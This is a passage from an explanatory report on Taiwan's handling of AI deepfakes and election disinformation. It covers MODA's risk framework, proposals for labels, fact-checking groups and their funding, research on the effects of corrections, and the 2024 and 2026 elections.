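The framework includes a risk type for "cognitive warfare and information sovereignty", which covers the systematic use of deepfakes and automated accounts to interfere in elections. A single advertisement in a county race is hardly systematic, although the hundreds of comparable videos probably are. It is also unclear which agency would run the assessment. The procedure begins with the AI uses in the industries an agency oversees, but the CEC oversees elections, which are not an industry. MODA deals with the platforms, but its power to fine them comes from the Fraud Act.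 A candidate would gain new rights only if the legislature amended the election act.

### What the ministries have issued

The first results were the three impact assessments that the legislature had requested, on human rights, children and gender. MODA sent questionnaires to ministries and experts in late January 2026 and held expert meetings on 9 February, and the cabinet sent the reports to the legislature on 20 March. All three use the same method. Respondents scored 18 scenarios from one to five for both likelihood and impact, and the reports ranked the scenarios by multiplying the two scores. Deepfakes ranked in the top three in every report, according to the Central News Agency, and the experts recommended giving them priority.

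These scores are opinions collected in under three weeks, and staff wrote the first drafts in four days. According to the reports, a high score shows relative concern but does not determine whether a scenario needs regulating. The scores are still useful evidence that specialists in quite different fields rated the same problem near the top.

Baker McKenzie noted in January that MODA aimed to publish the risk framework in the first quarter of 2026, but MODA released it on 7 July. It sorts the 20 types of risk into design flaws in AI systems, problems in how people use them, and wider effects on society. Tseng and Cheng point out in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework* that the framework does not directly bind AI applications outside government and excludes military ones. Its main users are the ministries that must now write rules for their own sectors.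 IFLR's *From principles to practice* expects financial regulators to be important in that work, which would help more against investment scams than election fakes.

The strategy committee has so far concentrated on development. At its first meeting, Premier Cho Jung-tai called for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that Taiwan controls, and said he wanted the island to be known for good uses of AI as well as manufacturing, SETN reported.

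### Should AI-made political content carry a label?

The Fraud Act already requires a notice on paid advertisements that contain a deepfake. For ordinary posts, labels depend on MODA's talks with Meta, Google and LINE. The ministry wants labels that viewers can easily see, but isn't asking for a standard size or position. Tsai Shou-chuan, who heads its digital strategy department, cited YouTube, which had put its AI notice below the video description, where people saw it only after clicking for more. The ministry wants the notice in a separate field directly under the video, Newtalk reported in October 2026.

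Calls for compulsory labels became prominent after the cooking-oil video that imitated President Lai's voice. On 27 July, two days after police visited the video's producer, a legal duty to label any political content in which AI simulates a real person's voice or image was proposed by Chin Meng-hua, who heads the technology law institute at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University. People who deliberately pass off such content as genuine, convincingly enough to mislead the public, would face clearer liability and penalties, according to the Central News Agency. Chin accepted that AI can make political expression cheaper and richer, but told ETtoday that an imitation the public cannot tell from the real president may be a crime rather than a joke.

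Others wanted limits but did not settle on labels. Fan Yun, an officer of the DPP's legislative caucus, left the legality of this video to the courts, the Central News Agency reported. The lawyer Huang Jen-hsien warned in SETN that fakes of the government's voice could destroy trust in official information. The KMT replied that the video was obvious satire, which is a reason not to punish it but a weaker objection to labeling it. A short on-screen label would have spoiled little of the joke and removed most of the dispute about whether anyone could be fooled.

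Labels cannot stop a determined deceiver, but a missing label is far easier to prove than an intention to swing an election. Prosecutors could use that evidence against someone in Taiwan who made an unlabelled clip, though they could do little about a content farm in China. Viewers who get used to labels might also take an unlabelled fake for a genuine recording. A labelling duty that applied to every amateur satirist would need small penalties and a chance to correct the omission, or it would discourage people it was not aimed at.

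Under MODA's framework, a ministry may use its existing powers to require the businesses it regulates to disclose deepfakes. Political parties and private citizens are not regulated businesses, so a general duty like Chin's would need a new statute. The most obvious opportunity is the review of the election act that the interior ministry announced on 3 December.

### Binding rules or room for industry

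Both the act and the framework urge restraint in regulating AI. Where other laws conflict with the act, Article 11 requires officials to favour new technology and services, as long as they respect the seven principles. The framework asks ministries to consider the downsides of not using AI, such as lost opportunities and weaker services, and to avoid rules that hold back innovation. It also suggests a single advice desk for smaller companies, which may lack the staff to comply with complicated rules. Stanford FSI's *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* recommends the act to other governments and stresses its aim of balancing industry with rights and safety.

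The argument for binding rules is that principles without penalties leave everything to ministries that must also promote the industry. The Fraud Act supports this argument, since the prospect of fines hurried Meta into verifying advertisers. Meta faces no such threat in the labelling talks, and after about ten months it had not finished adjusting its systems. Part of the delay may be technical, because finding hidden marks in millions of files is harder than checking an advertiser's identity.

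Concern about harming industry seems a poor reason to delay rules on deepfakes, because most harmful uses are already illegal and a few very large foreign platforms would pay most of the cost of labelling. It is a better reason to go slowly on AI in hiring, medicine or lending, where a clumsy rule could block useful products from small Taiwanese companies.

The framework treats new forms of deepfake abuse as an example of a high-risk use that keeps changing, and advises ministries to collect cases so they can improve their rules later. The act sets no consequence for a ministry that misses the two-year deadline. A ministry that takes the full two years will finish on 14 January 2028, around the date of the next presidential election and too late for its rules to help in that campaign.

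## How do Taiwan's fact-checkers work?

Police and platforms deal with only part of the false material that circulates in Taiwan and leave much of the rest to civic fact-checking groups. These groups find out whether a claim is true, publish their evidence and send the answer to people who ask. Some employ journalists, while others rely on volunteers known to readers only by their usernames. The best-known group, the Taiwan FactCheck Center, got about four-fifths of its income in 2025 from two American technology companies.

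### The groups and their methods

MyGoPen, which began in 2015, is the oldest of the main groups. Its founder, the engineer Yeh Tzu-yang, saw false messages mislead friends and relatives, so he built a site where people could search for corrections. The name sounds like the Taiwanese for "stop deceiving people", as Yeh explained in a radio interview published by the Taiwan FactCheck Center. Cofacts went online in 2017 and the Center opened in 2018, according to Li and Su's *真相探勘者*, an account of the three groups.

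The Center works like a small newsroom. Its reporters choose claims that are already spreading, phone the people and agencies concerned, consult experts and publish a report. When Chen Hui-min became its editor-in-chief in 2019, the work was so unfamiliar that some people they phoned asked whether the call was about taxes. In 2022, during Chinese military drills, her team exposed a fake photograph that seemed to show Chinese forces watching a Taiwanese power station. It came from China's Xinhua news agency, and the Associated Press had sent it to news outlets around the world before withdrawing it, as Chen Hui-min (2026) recalls in *事實查核工作如何面對 AI時代的資訊操弄*.

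In 2025 Chen and several partners founded another group, Fact Link, to investigate organised manipulation as well as individual rumours. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which is based at the Poynter Institute in the United States and sets standards for the field, has certified three Taiwanese groups, according to Liu Jia-Rong's law thesis *Deciding What's True* (2026): the Center, MyGoPen and 全民查假會社 (roughly, the People's Fact-Checking Society).

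Research groups such as Doublethink Lab and IORG start from the accounts that spread a story and look for signs that they work together. Tim Niven, Doublethink Lab's deputy head, told Melbourne Asia Review that fact-checking has significant limits because it begins only after a falsehood has spread. He would put more effort into long-term campaigns against broad themes, such as the idea that democracy is chaos, though he admits that reaching people outside one's own circle is extremely hard. Chen, from the fact-checking side, has come to a similar view. She compares fact-checkers to ground troops who fight one rumour at a time, and now wants journalists to ask who benefits from a campaign and how it works.

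### One message through Cofacts

LINE chats are private, so fact-checkers cannot search them for rumours. Cofacts relies on users to forward doubtful messages to its chatbot. One user sent it a phone screenshot of a news page with pictures that supposedly showed a well-known businessman with a mistress. A message like this passes through the following steps:

1. The chatbot saves the message. If it is a picture or a video, the system also transcribes any words in it, so that volunteers can search for them. In this case the transcript included even the time on the phone's clock.
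2. The chatbot looks for the message in its database, as *The Evolution of Rumors on a Closed Platform during COVID-19* (2021) describes. People often shorten a rumour or add a greeting before passing it on, so the search has to find similar messages as well as identical ones.
3. If someone has already answered the message, the user gets that answer at once.
4. If nobody has, the message waits for a volunteer. Meanwhile its page advises readers to stay sceptical and may show a preliminary analysis written by AI.
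5. A volunteer marks the message as containing misinformation, true information or a personal perspective, or as an invalid request, and then writes an explanation and lists sources.
6. Readers can rate the reply as helpful or unhelpful, and other volunteers can add replies of their own.

A volunteer can attach one reply to several versions of the same rumour, which saves most of the work when an old story returns. Reusing replies also preserves weak ones. About nine years ago, a volunteer called Lew Lew replied to a chain letter claiming that a sex-education movement had infiltrated Taiwan's schools. The reply, which is still attached to the letter, says only that YouTube had removed the linked video for breaking its rules on spam and fraud, which doesn't establish whether the claim was true.

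In the case of the businessman, a volunteer called E concluded that the pictures were very probably altered and that AI had generated some of them. E pointed to a ring finger and little finger that were too thin, a necklace pendant without a chain, a head too large for its body and a jagged edge where a towel met the carpet. These are sensible reasons for doubt, but E did not find the original photographs, and E's sources were a general guide by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and a Center report on a different picture. Looking for visual flaws will miss more fakes as image generators improve, and it may lead careful people to find faults in genuine photographs.

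Replies appear without an editor's approval. On one page about a video, a volunteer explains that a program swapped people's hands and feet. Below that is a second reply of random letters, which looks like a test. Another volunteer says a video is a digital composite but marks it as a personal perspective, even though whether a video is a composite is a question of fact.

The verdicts can also mislead because a volunteer may check only part of a message. One message praised Puma Shen as a gentleman, called the KMT and the Chinese Communist Party evil, and complained that China had pursued Shen but not a Chinese drug trafficker. A volunteer confirmed the facts about the trafficker and marked the message as containing true information. Someone who read only the label might think Cofacts had endorsed its political opinions too.

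A different weakness of the AI analysis is that it tends to give advice that would suit almost any message. When somebody submitted a news report in December 2025 that Meta might withdraw its money from the Center, the AI analysis told readers to question the source, doubt the claims and look for other reports, even though several established news outlets were carrying the story. Such advice is unlikely to be wrong, but it doesn't help users tell a false report from a true one.

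### The Shen drug video

Checking the face-swapped video of Shen took more than a volunteer looking for odd fingers. The video circulated before the November 2026 election as part of a campaign by a network linked to China. It was about 23 seconds long and showed a man who resembled Shen breathing out white smoke and looking dazed. One account that shared it wrote that an old video of him taking drugs had been found.

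Fact Link examined it in three ways, as its head of investigations, Ma Li-hsin, told Radio Free Asia:

- **The original footage.** The checkers found a clip by a Chinese internet user who inhales something, breathes out smoke and looks dazed. The background and small details matched those in the Shen video. Ma concluded that somebody had replaced the man's face and then made minor changes with AI.
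- **Forensic advice.** Hsu Chih-chung, who works on detecting AI images at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, confirmed that AI had generated part of the video.
- **The accounts.** Fact Link looked at the first accounts to share the video on Threads, TikTok and Facebook. One had posted malicious deepfakes before, one gave its location as China and one specialised in AI political memes. Another had an Instagram account of the same name with no followers.

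The original clip is the best of this evidence because anybody can compare the two videos without trusting Fact Link or Hsu. The accounts show that the first people to spread the video were unreliable, which is weaker evidence of whether it was genuine. Fact Link published the result on its website, and Radio Free Asia reported it on 8 November, 20 days before the vote. Information on how long the check took is not readily available.

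Checkers have good reason to look for the original before using a detection program. In 2024 Lee Chih-te's team at Asia Fact Check Lab tested a recording in which Lai Ching-te seemed to criticise Tsai Ing-wen. The detection tool found no obvious editing and a voiceprint very close to Lai's, so a checker who relied on it alone might have declared the recording genuine. The team then traced the recording to an account on a Chinese platform that had posted falsehoods before, and noticed that the speaker never paused or took a breath, according to the Center's report of a 2024 workshop.

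Hsu says that detecting AI content with AI is very difficult and will become harder. In an interview with the Center's education director and a radio host, he explained that a face swap leaves clues, such as a mouth that blurs or never quite closes, but that a picture generated from scratch leaves fewer. Such a picture also has no original to find. The method that exposed the Shen video therefore suits fakes that reuse real footage, which have been the most common so far. The Center found the same technique in a wave of Chinese-made videos in late 2024. Ma, then a reporter at the Center, showed that one of them used footage from a political talk show to make a retired general, Yu Pei-chen, appear to say he would surrender if Chinese troops landed.

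Fact Link's report could not start the two-day removal deadline because that requires a police certificate. A fact-checker can help a campaign answer reporters while it waits for the certificate, and can also help people the act does not protect.

### The 2025 recall votes

AI played little part in the false claims that the Center checked before the first round of recall votes on 26 July 2025. Li (2025), in *An Analysis of False Information Surrounding the Taiwanese “Great Recall” Vote*, studied the claims that spread from mid-June to late July. Most were written posts on Threads and Facebook about how the vote would work.

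Some rumours were left over from earlier elections, such as the claims that the government had replaced transparent ballot boxes with paper ones to cheat and that voters should bring their own ink because the official ink would vanish. False voting dates also circulated before the Central Election Commission announced the real ones. After the announcement, a popular rumour was that KMT-run local governments had moved polling stations to confuse people who wanted to remove the party's legislators. Another was that the DPP had moved them to discourage the other side.

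The rumour was right that some polling stations had moved but wrong about the motive. The Center found that officials had too little time to book the usual buildings. Claims like this are common and awkward to rate, since "false" would look wrong to a voter standing outside a locked school.

Li also found that the fake videos in which Tsai urged people to vote for the recall were re-edited from footage of her earlier presidential campaign, which their maker could have done with simple software. The OECD's incident database describes them as AI-generated. Another re-edited video showed Han Kuo-yu, the KMT president of the legislature, asking people not to vote, but his plea came from his own recall as mayor of Kaohsiung in 2020. Such videos mislead viewers just as AI-generated ones do, but a search for traces of AI might have found none.

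Most of the claims seemed to come from people in Taiwan. Li thinks many were worried citizens who wanted to warn others. Politicians also spread an exaggerated story about ballots that already had ink on them, and some news reports made rumours worse. This is weak evidence that China stayed out of the campaign, because the analysis covered only false claims and Li notes that motives are hard to establish. The fake dating profiles that Doublethink Lab reported, which repeated a slogan against the DPP's camp, would not have been included, since a slogan contains no factual claim.

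### Volume, speed and accuracy

Cofacts received about 209,000 forwarded messages in a year, according to a March 2020 figure in civictech.guide's *Cofacts* (2021). A fact-checking chatbot on LINE received 210,221 between January and July 2020, many of them about COVID-19. That is almost 1,000 a day, far more than any group could investigate separately, so matching repeated messages to existing fact-checks matters more than writing new ones quickly. Cofacts now counts more than 45,000 verified items.

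According to the Center's report on a 2022 survey, 55 per cent of people in Taiwan had heard of the fact-checking groups and about 40 per cent had used them, up from fewer than 10 per cent in 2019. People were most likely to discuss a doubtful message with family or friends. These figures do not measure whether corrections change people's minds.

Median response times are not readily available, but Chen Hui-min describes checks on two election nights that took very different amounts of time. In 2020, a video seemed to show an official calling out votes for candidate 2 while another official marked them for candidate 3. Chen's colleagues worked out in 15 minutes that the sound came from the legislative count while the camera pointed at the presidential tally. On election night in 2024, another video appeared to show ballots hidden in the bottom of a box. The team could not establish where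 or when it was filmed, and the youngest checker voted against publishing. The next day they worked out that the building looked like a primary school, probably in Pingtung County, and traced the polling station.

Waiting was the right decision, because a wrong correction on election night could have done more damage than the video. But it left the rumour unanswered when people most wanted an answer. Volunteers hold no such vote, which helps explain why they can be faster. In a 2023 comparison of Cofacts with MyGoPen and the Center, Andy Zhao and Mor Naaman of Cornell University found that the volunteers often answered sooner, covered a different range of subjects and were broadly as accurate.

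That comparison predates the recent wave of AI video, which is harder for a volunteer to judge than a written claim about food or traffic rules. It also covers only rumours that both groups have checked. These tend to be the popular ones, so it is weaker evidence about obscure messages that only one volunteer looks at. No newer comparison is readily available, but one should not be hard to make, because Cofacts publishes its messages and replies as an open dataset, which had grown to 13.8 million rows by September 2024.

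### Who pays

The Center refuses advertising and money from political parties, politicians and the government. Its FAQ about Meta lists its main sources of income as content licensing, donations, and project grants. For example, Google's charity supported its media-literacy work, and the American non-profit Meedan paid for a system to respond to emergencies.

The licensing income comes mostly from Meta, which buys the Center's reports. When the Center rates a post as false, Meta shows it to fewer people, adds a warning and links to the report. Meta does not delete the post or suspend the account on that basis, although people still write to the Center asking for their accounts back. Meta separately removes content that breaks its own rules, such as those against hate speech.

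The arrangement gives a small organisation influence over what millions of people see, but it also makes the Center heavily dependent on funding from technology companies. Meta supplied nearly half of its revenue in 2025 and Google more than 30 per cent (Chin, 2025, *Fact-checker ‘in crisis’ as Meta withdraws funding*). Some reports, including Taiwan News, say that the Center relies entirely on private donations, which is misleading because the Center checks posts on Meta's platforms.

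Most of the donations came from foundations set up by the American financier George Soros, which gave the Center NT$14.49 million between 2021 and 2024. They provided 91 per cent of all donations on its published list in 2022 and 88 per cent in 2023. The money stopped after the second half of 2024. A rumour later claimed that it had come from the US government's aid agency, USAID. The Center responded by publishing the annual sums and asking its former contact at the foundations, who called the story fake news. The published accounts are better evidence than the contact's word, but they show only who paid the Center, not where the donor's money came from.

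Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. The Center's English appeal for donations warned that the programme would probably end elsewhere too. By December 2025 the Center faced an "existential crisis", and TVBS News' *Taiwan fact-check center at risk as Meta may pull funding* (2025) reported that the money could stop within weeks. The Center was still publishing on 29 June 2026, the date of a report cited in Liu Jia-Rong's thesis. Information on whether Meta renewed the contract is not readily available.

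Fact-checkers elsewhere have had similar trouble. In a survey in early 2025, 30 per cent of certified groups said they might publish less and 8 per cent said they might close, according to 何 (2025), *【2024年事實查核形勢報告】科技公司紛畫界線 加深查核組織營運不確定性*. A year later, 62 per cent said their audiences had grown during 2025, but 76 per cent described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026). On average, grants had replaced Meta as the largest source of income, at 46.2 per cent. The Center was unusually exposed because so much of its 2025 revenue still came from Meta.

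MyGoPen also works with platforms. In September 2026 it advised TikTok on a campaign against rumours in which four popular creators showed users how to check a claim, as 黃 (2026) reports in *TikTok推動數位素養教育 邀請創作者示範如何破解網路謠言*. Users who finished a quiz could win an iPhone. The campaign probably reached young people who would never visit a fact-checking site. It also presented TikTok's blue tick as a guide to credibility, although the tick mainly shows that an account belongs to the person it names. The partnership is sensitive because TikTok belongs to a Chinese company and MyGoPen may have to check its videos.

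### Charges of partisanship

Critics have called the fact-checkers blue, green and red, the colours of the KMT, the DPP and the Chinese Communist Party. Editors of the Center and MyGoPen discussed on a 2022 radio programme these labels and the threats that sometimes came with them. The most persistent criticism comes from the KMT's side. A 2020 commentary in the China Times, a newspaper friendly to the party, accused fact-checkers of letting the government lie and acting as its auxiliaries.

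The Center has also angered people on the other side. In 2025 its chairman, Lo Shih-hung, wrote on his personal Facebook page that the government's expulsion of a Chinese woman married to a Taiwanese man had legal flaws. After furious reactions online, he apologised and said the responsibility was his alone, and the Center's board published a statement about the post. Liu Jia-Rong's thesis cites coverage of the episode. It also criticises how all three certified groups are organised and how they check claims, although Lo was one of its examiners.

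Liu thinks that fact-checkers deserve to survive but should stay independent of the state, and worries that Taiwan's government is drawing them closer. The abandoned platform bill of 2022 would have required platforms to prioritise reports of unlawful content from organisations known as "trusted flaggers". The European Union has such a system, in which national authorities approve these organisations and can withdraw the approval. A Taiwanese group with that status would have a reason to avoid offending the officials who granted it, even if the group took no public money.

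Liu also reviews general objections to fact-checking. Checkers may choose topics according to their politics, merge several claims into one verdict, split a single claim into parts or judge predictions that nobody can yet test. Some of these objections apply to the Cofacts verdict on the message about Shen. They apply less to the Center's work on the recall votes, where it rejected some rumours that hurt the KMT and others that hurt the DPP.

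Critics can point to personal links. Shen, then an academic, spoke at a 2023 film event held by the Center's foundation. Three years later Fact Link, whose founder and head of investigations had both worked at the Center, exposed the video against him. A KMT voter might reasonably wonder whether checkers would work as hard for a KMT candidate. The side-by-side comparison of the two clips answers any doubt about that check, but not about which videos the group chooses to examine. Groups could address that doubt by publishing the claims they received but decided not to check, and explaining why.

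## Do false stories and corrections change what Taiwanese voters believe?

Research from Taiwan only partly answers this question. In the most detailed experiment, a false political story barely changed the opinions of the people who read it, but the government's denial changed several of those opinions. No readily available study shows that false stories changed votes. The clearest sign of harm is a loss of trust in the vote count. Just after the January 2024 presidential election, about one adult in seven told pollsters that the count had been unfair, three times as many as in 2020.

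### Four separate effects

A video can reach people without convincing them, or convince them without changing their vote. It can also leave their vote alone and still make them doubt the count. Each effect needs a different kind of study:

- Exposure is whether people saw the material. Platform records are the best evidence, because people forget most of what they scroll past.
- Belief is whether they thought it was true. An experiment can show this if chance decides who sees the story and who doesn't.
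- Vote choice is the hardest to study. Researchers would have to follow the same voters before and after an election and compare people whose exposure differed for reasons unrelated to their politics. A platform could arrange this by hiding known fakes from a random sample of users.
- Trust in elections needs the same question after every vote, preferably put to the same people.

Most Taiwanese figures on exposure to misinformation are self-reported. Li reports in *Truth Matters* that National Taiwan University surveyed 2,422 adults online in October 2024, and 95 per cent said they had received misinformation, up from 83 per cent in 2023. The answers partly reflect suspicion, because people who call every hostile news report fake would say yes, and people who believed a false story would not count it.

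*US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election* examined LINE, Facebook and PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board, and found most of the misinformation in groups friendly to China, so much of it probably reached people who already agreed with it. That limits how many votes it could have changed, although it may have made supporters more determined. The study did not cover TikTok or YouTube, where false stories about the vote count spread fastest.

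### One rumour and its denial

Bauer and Wilson (2022), in *Reactions to China-linked Fake News*, tested a rumour on 561 Taiwanese citizens in December 2019, a month before a presidential election. The rumour, which came from Facebook posts by former KMT legislator Chiu Yi, was that President Tsai Ing-wen's government was considering leasing Taiping Island, which Taiwan holds in the South China Sea, to the United States as a military outpost. Bauer and Wilson chose an existing rumour because they thought it unethical to invent one.

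Participants were randomly assigned to three groups of about equal size. One saw nothing, one saw the rumour, and one saw the rumour followed by the foreign ministry's denial. All participants then rated the Chinese government and Taiwan's two main parties on seven-point scales and gave their views on independence on a six-point scale. Those who had seen the rumour also rated its credibility. The table shows the average differences between groups. An asterisk marks a difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

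| Opinion | Rumour, compared with nothing | Rumour and denial, compared with rumour alone |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the rumour | – | −0.30 |
| Approval of the Chinese government | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Support for independence | +0.02 | +0.36* |
| Approval of the DPP | −0.27 | +0.37* |
| Approval of the KMT | +0.04 | −0.34* |

The denial's effect on belief in the rumour was small and uncertain. Allowing for sampling error, it could have lowered the average credibility rating by anywhere from zero to about 0.7 points, and the rating stayed above three out of seven even after the denial. The rumour seems to have slightly lowered approval of the DPP, which the denial restored.

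The denial had the largest effect on supporters of the KMT and its allies, lowering their rating of the rumour's credibility by 1.13 points, even though the rumour hurt the other side. Supporters of the DPP's camp hardly changed their ratings, perhaps because they already doubted the rumour. The groups of party supporters were small, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The strongest result is the increase in support for independence, which appeared in both political camps. It was the only result that remained statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The rumour alone left views on independence almost unchanged. Neither the rumour nor the denial mentioned China, but Bauer and Wilson think participants suspected Beijing and reacted against it. If they are right, a false story can damage Beijing's cause, but only once somebody exposes it.

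Participants read a single story that was already more than three years old and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. They were better educated than the public and leaned slightly towards the DPP's camp. Tsai had also made Chinese infiltration a central campaign issue, so they may have been unusually ready to suspect Beijing. The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of watching hundreds of mocking videos over a year, many of which make no claim that anyone could deny.

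### Corrections, warnings and lessons

Victoria Chen found that factual corrections of political misinformation in Taiwan did not strengthen the beliefs they were meant to remove, according to Snurb's (2024) conference notes, *No Backfire Effects from Factual Corrections to Misinformation in Taiwan*. Fact-checkers have sometimes worried about this effect. Together with the Taiping experiment, the finding suggests that correcting a story is usually safe, though it may still achieve little.

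A Hong Kong experiment on a more bitter dispute was less encouraging. Lu, Tsang and colleagues showed false stories about protesters or the police to a representative sample, followed by one of three kinds of correction: facts, a narrative, or advice on judging information. None of them significantly reduced belief in the stories. Taiwanese voters may react differently, but corrections may not work as well on a question of political loyalty as on a food-safety scare.

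Who makes the correction may also matter. *Credibility of misinformation source moderates the effectiveness*, an experiment listed among National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University's research, compared corrections from other users with corrections from an algorithm. User corrections reduced the credibility of a false post more. When the post came from a highly credible source, user corrections still lowered its credibility but no longer had an advantage in changing people's attitudes towards it. The published abstract does not give the participants' country, so they may not have been Taiwanese.

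If the finding holds in Taiwan, a relative who forwards a fact-check in a family LINE group may persuade more people than an automatic label on Facebook. In the National Taiwan University survey, 77 per cent of respondents said they discussed doubtful information with friends and family, and 83 per cent said they would correct a friend or relative who shared something false. The share who considered the fact-checking groups credible rose from 60 to 68 per cent in a year. These answers show a growing audience for corrections, but people who look up a fact-check probably already doubt the claim.

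Taiwanese experiments on advance warnings, media-literacy lessons, people's ability to spot deepfakes, or the fact-check labels Meta puts on posts are not readily available. Only Meta could easily test its labels, by hiding them from some users.

Just after the 2024 presidential election, the Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation asked 1,083 adults by telephone whether China's interference had been serious (*2024台灣總統選民的抉擇及其影響*, 2024). Overall, 37 per cent said yes and 50 per cent said no. Among DPP supporters, 66 per cent said yes, compared with 27 per cent of TPP supporters and 16 per cent of KMT supporters. The foundation concluded that the DPP's repeated warnings had persuaded only its own supporters. That is plausible, although DPP supporters may have thought the interference was serious even without the warnings.

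The foundation also took the answers as indirect confirmation that there had been no strong interference. That doesn't follow, because voters wouldn't notice interference by an operation that hid its origin well.

The evidence on deepfakes is even thinner. In the university survey, 38 per cent said they occasionally came across AI-made misinformation and 8 per cent said they often did. Frequent AI users reported seeing more of it and were more confident that they could detect it, but their confidence may have little to do with skill. A useful test would mix genuine and fake clips and count both kinds of mistake, because someone who called everything fake would catch every deepfake but also reject every genuine recording.

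### The vote-rigging videos of January 2024

The false stories that seem to have done the most measurable harm needed little or no AI. Weeks before the presidential vote of 13 January 2024, posts claimed that the government would use special ink and ballot boxes with hidden openings, or that American teams would help it alter the election commission's data. *Dissecting the false claims of electoral fraud* (Li, 2024) reports that nearly half of the fraud claims the Taiwan FactCheck Center examined in that period repeated rumours from earlier elections.

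The larger wave came during and after the count. One video showed a poll worker taking a stack of ballots from a large black bag and presented this as proof of fraud. Other posts used photographs of tally sheets or odd numbers on live television. Most of the images were genuine and showed either normal procedure or a mistake that staff quickly corrected. But in at least one video, someone had spliced different scenes together so that workers seemed to add votes for particular candidates. Compilations drew millions of viewers on platforms such as YouTube, and influencers with many young followers shared them.

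The makers are hard to identify. Many of the pictures came from people inside the polling stations, and the comments were in everyday Taiwanese phrasing. Some of the anger was clearly domestic, since supporters of the TPP's Ko Wen-je, who had come third, blamed fraud for the gap between the party's own polls and the result. Madjar and Chung reported in *TPP rejects claims of large-scale voting fraud* that Ko rejected claims of large-scale fraud and said the party's polling had been inaccurate.

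Taiwan's vote counting made these claims unusually easy to check. There is no postal voting, and staff at each polling station count the ballots by hand, holding up each one, announcing the vote and recording it on a public tally. Party observers and any citizen can watch. Fact-checkers could work out which station a video came from, interview the staff and observers, and compare the station's records with the television and commission figures. But open counting also allowed any spectator to film an ordinary mistake and start a rumour by posting it with a false explanation.

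The claims faded within a few days. Li credits the open count, the fact-checkers, news outlets that reported the corrections and popular YouTubers who explained how counting works. But Li works for the Center, one of the groups credited, and does not compare this case with a similar rumour that nobody answered. Both losing candidates had also conceded on election night, so no politician of national standing kept the story going. Where a losing candidate encourages such claims, the same rebuttals might have much less effect.

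### What happened to trust in the count

The best evidence on trust is the Central Election Commission's *第16任總統副總統及第11屆立法委員選舉選務滿意度民意調查* (2024), a telephone survey of 1,447 adults between 14 and 18 January 2024. Since 2016, the commission has asked the same question about whether its counting was fair.

| Vote | Fair (%) | Unfair (%) | No clear answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, president and legislature | 66.4 | 1.8 | 31.8 |
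| 2018, local elections and ten referendums | 44.7 | 44.2 | 11.0 |
| 2020, president and legislature | 77.8 | 4.9 | 17.3 |
| 2021, referendums | 65.4 | 6.4 | 28.2 |
| 2022, local elections and constitutional referendum | 67.7 | 4.2 | 28.0 |
| 2024, president and legislature | 64.1 | 15.2 | 20.7 |

In its report, the commission blames videos on TikTok and other platforms, but it considers the damage small and credits its own prompt rebuttal for that. The share of people who called the count fair fell by only 3.6 points from 2022, but by 13.7 points from 2020, the previous presidential election. The share who called it unfair rose by more than ten points in both comparisons, far more than sampling error could explain.

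The survey did not ask whether people had seen the videos, so the link to TikTok is an inference, though a reasonable one. Of the 126 people dissatisfied with how the commission ran the election, 54 per cent complained that staff had not followed the normal counting procedure, the same claim the videos made. Overall satisfaction was 84 per cent, slightly higher than in 2022.

Graduates, students and people aged 20 to 39 were the most likely to call the election unfair. Younger people were more likely to see the videos, but they were also more likely to have voted for Ko, who had the support of 56 per cent of voters aged 25 to 34 in the foundation's poll. People who back a losing candidate have a reason to distrust the result. Defeat alone does not explain the distrust, since the KMT lost in 2020 and few people doubted that count. To separate the two causes, the survey would have had to record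 both how people voted and which videos they had seen.

The commission's interviewers were calling people while the rumours were still spreading, and no later survey is readily available to show whether the doubters changed their minds. The 2018 vote suggests that they could have. Ten referendums that year caused such long queues that some stations were counting votes while people were still voting at others, and 44 per cent of people called the count unfair. At the next vote, in January 2020, after the commission had added 1,340 polling stations, fewer than 5 per cent did. The administrative failure in 2018 thus coincided with much more distrust than the 2024 rumours did, and better administration seems to have restored trust.

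### What the 2026 result can tell us

Puma Shen, the most prominent target of fake videos, conceded the November 2026 Taipei mayoral race to Chiang Wan-an within four hours of the polls closing. With most polling stations counted, Chiang had about 53.8 per cent of the vote and Shen 45.6 per cent, according to Inquisitr's *Taipei Mayor Chiang Wan-an wins another term as Puma Shen concedes* (2026).

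Shen's party, the DPP, did well elsewhere. On election night it was on course to win the most votes across the island for the first time since 2014 (The Straits Times, *Taiwan’s ruling DPP concedes Taipei race, gains key cities*, 2026). It gained the large city of Taichung, and losing that city complicates the KMT's choice of a presidential candidate for 2028, according to Chew's *DPP’s Puma Shen fails to win Taipei, but makes waves* (2026).

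Shen lost while his party was gaining, but other factors would be enough to explain his defeat without the videos. Taipei last elected a DPP mayor in 1994, and Chiang was the incumbent. Chiang also kept the support of the capital's older and more conservative voters, according to The Straits Times' *Taipei mayor re-elected in tight race; opponent Puma Shen concedes defeat* (2026).

The polls seem to offer better evidence of a late effect. Surveys in the weeks before the vote showed Shen closing the gap or slightly ahead, according to CNA's *Taipei mayor re-elected in tight election race* (2026), but he lost by about eight points. A flood of fakes in the last days could explain the difference, but the polls may also have reached too few KMT voters, or KMT voters may have been reluctant to answer. The foundation's January 2024 poll had this problem even after the election. Among people who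 said they had voted, Lai led the KMT's candidate by 11.6 points, but his actual lead was 6.6.

The DPP was the campaign's main target and gained ground, but this doesn't establish that the videos failed or even helped the party by making voters angry with China. The Taiping experiment gives that idea some support, but voters also judge mayors on local matters, and the DPP might have gained even more without the videos.

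Suppose the fakes moved one voter in every hundred from Shen to Chiang. Without them, Shen would have had about 46.6 per cent and still lost. In a race decided by one point, the same effect would have changed the winner. Whether the fakes change the winner therefore depends on how close the race already was, so the result is almost no evidence of how many minds the videos changed. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how the same voters would have acted without seeing the videos.

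### Doubt and fatigue

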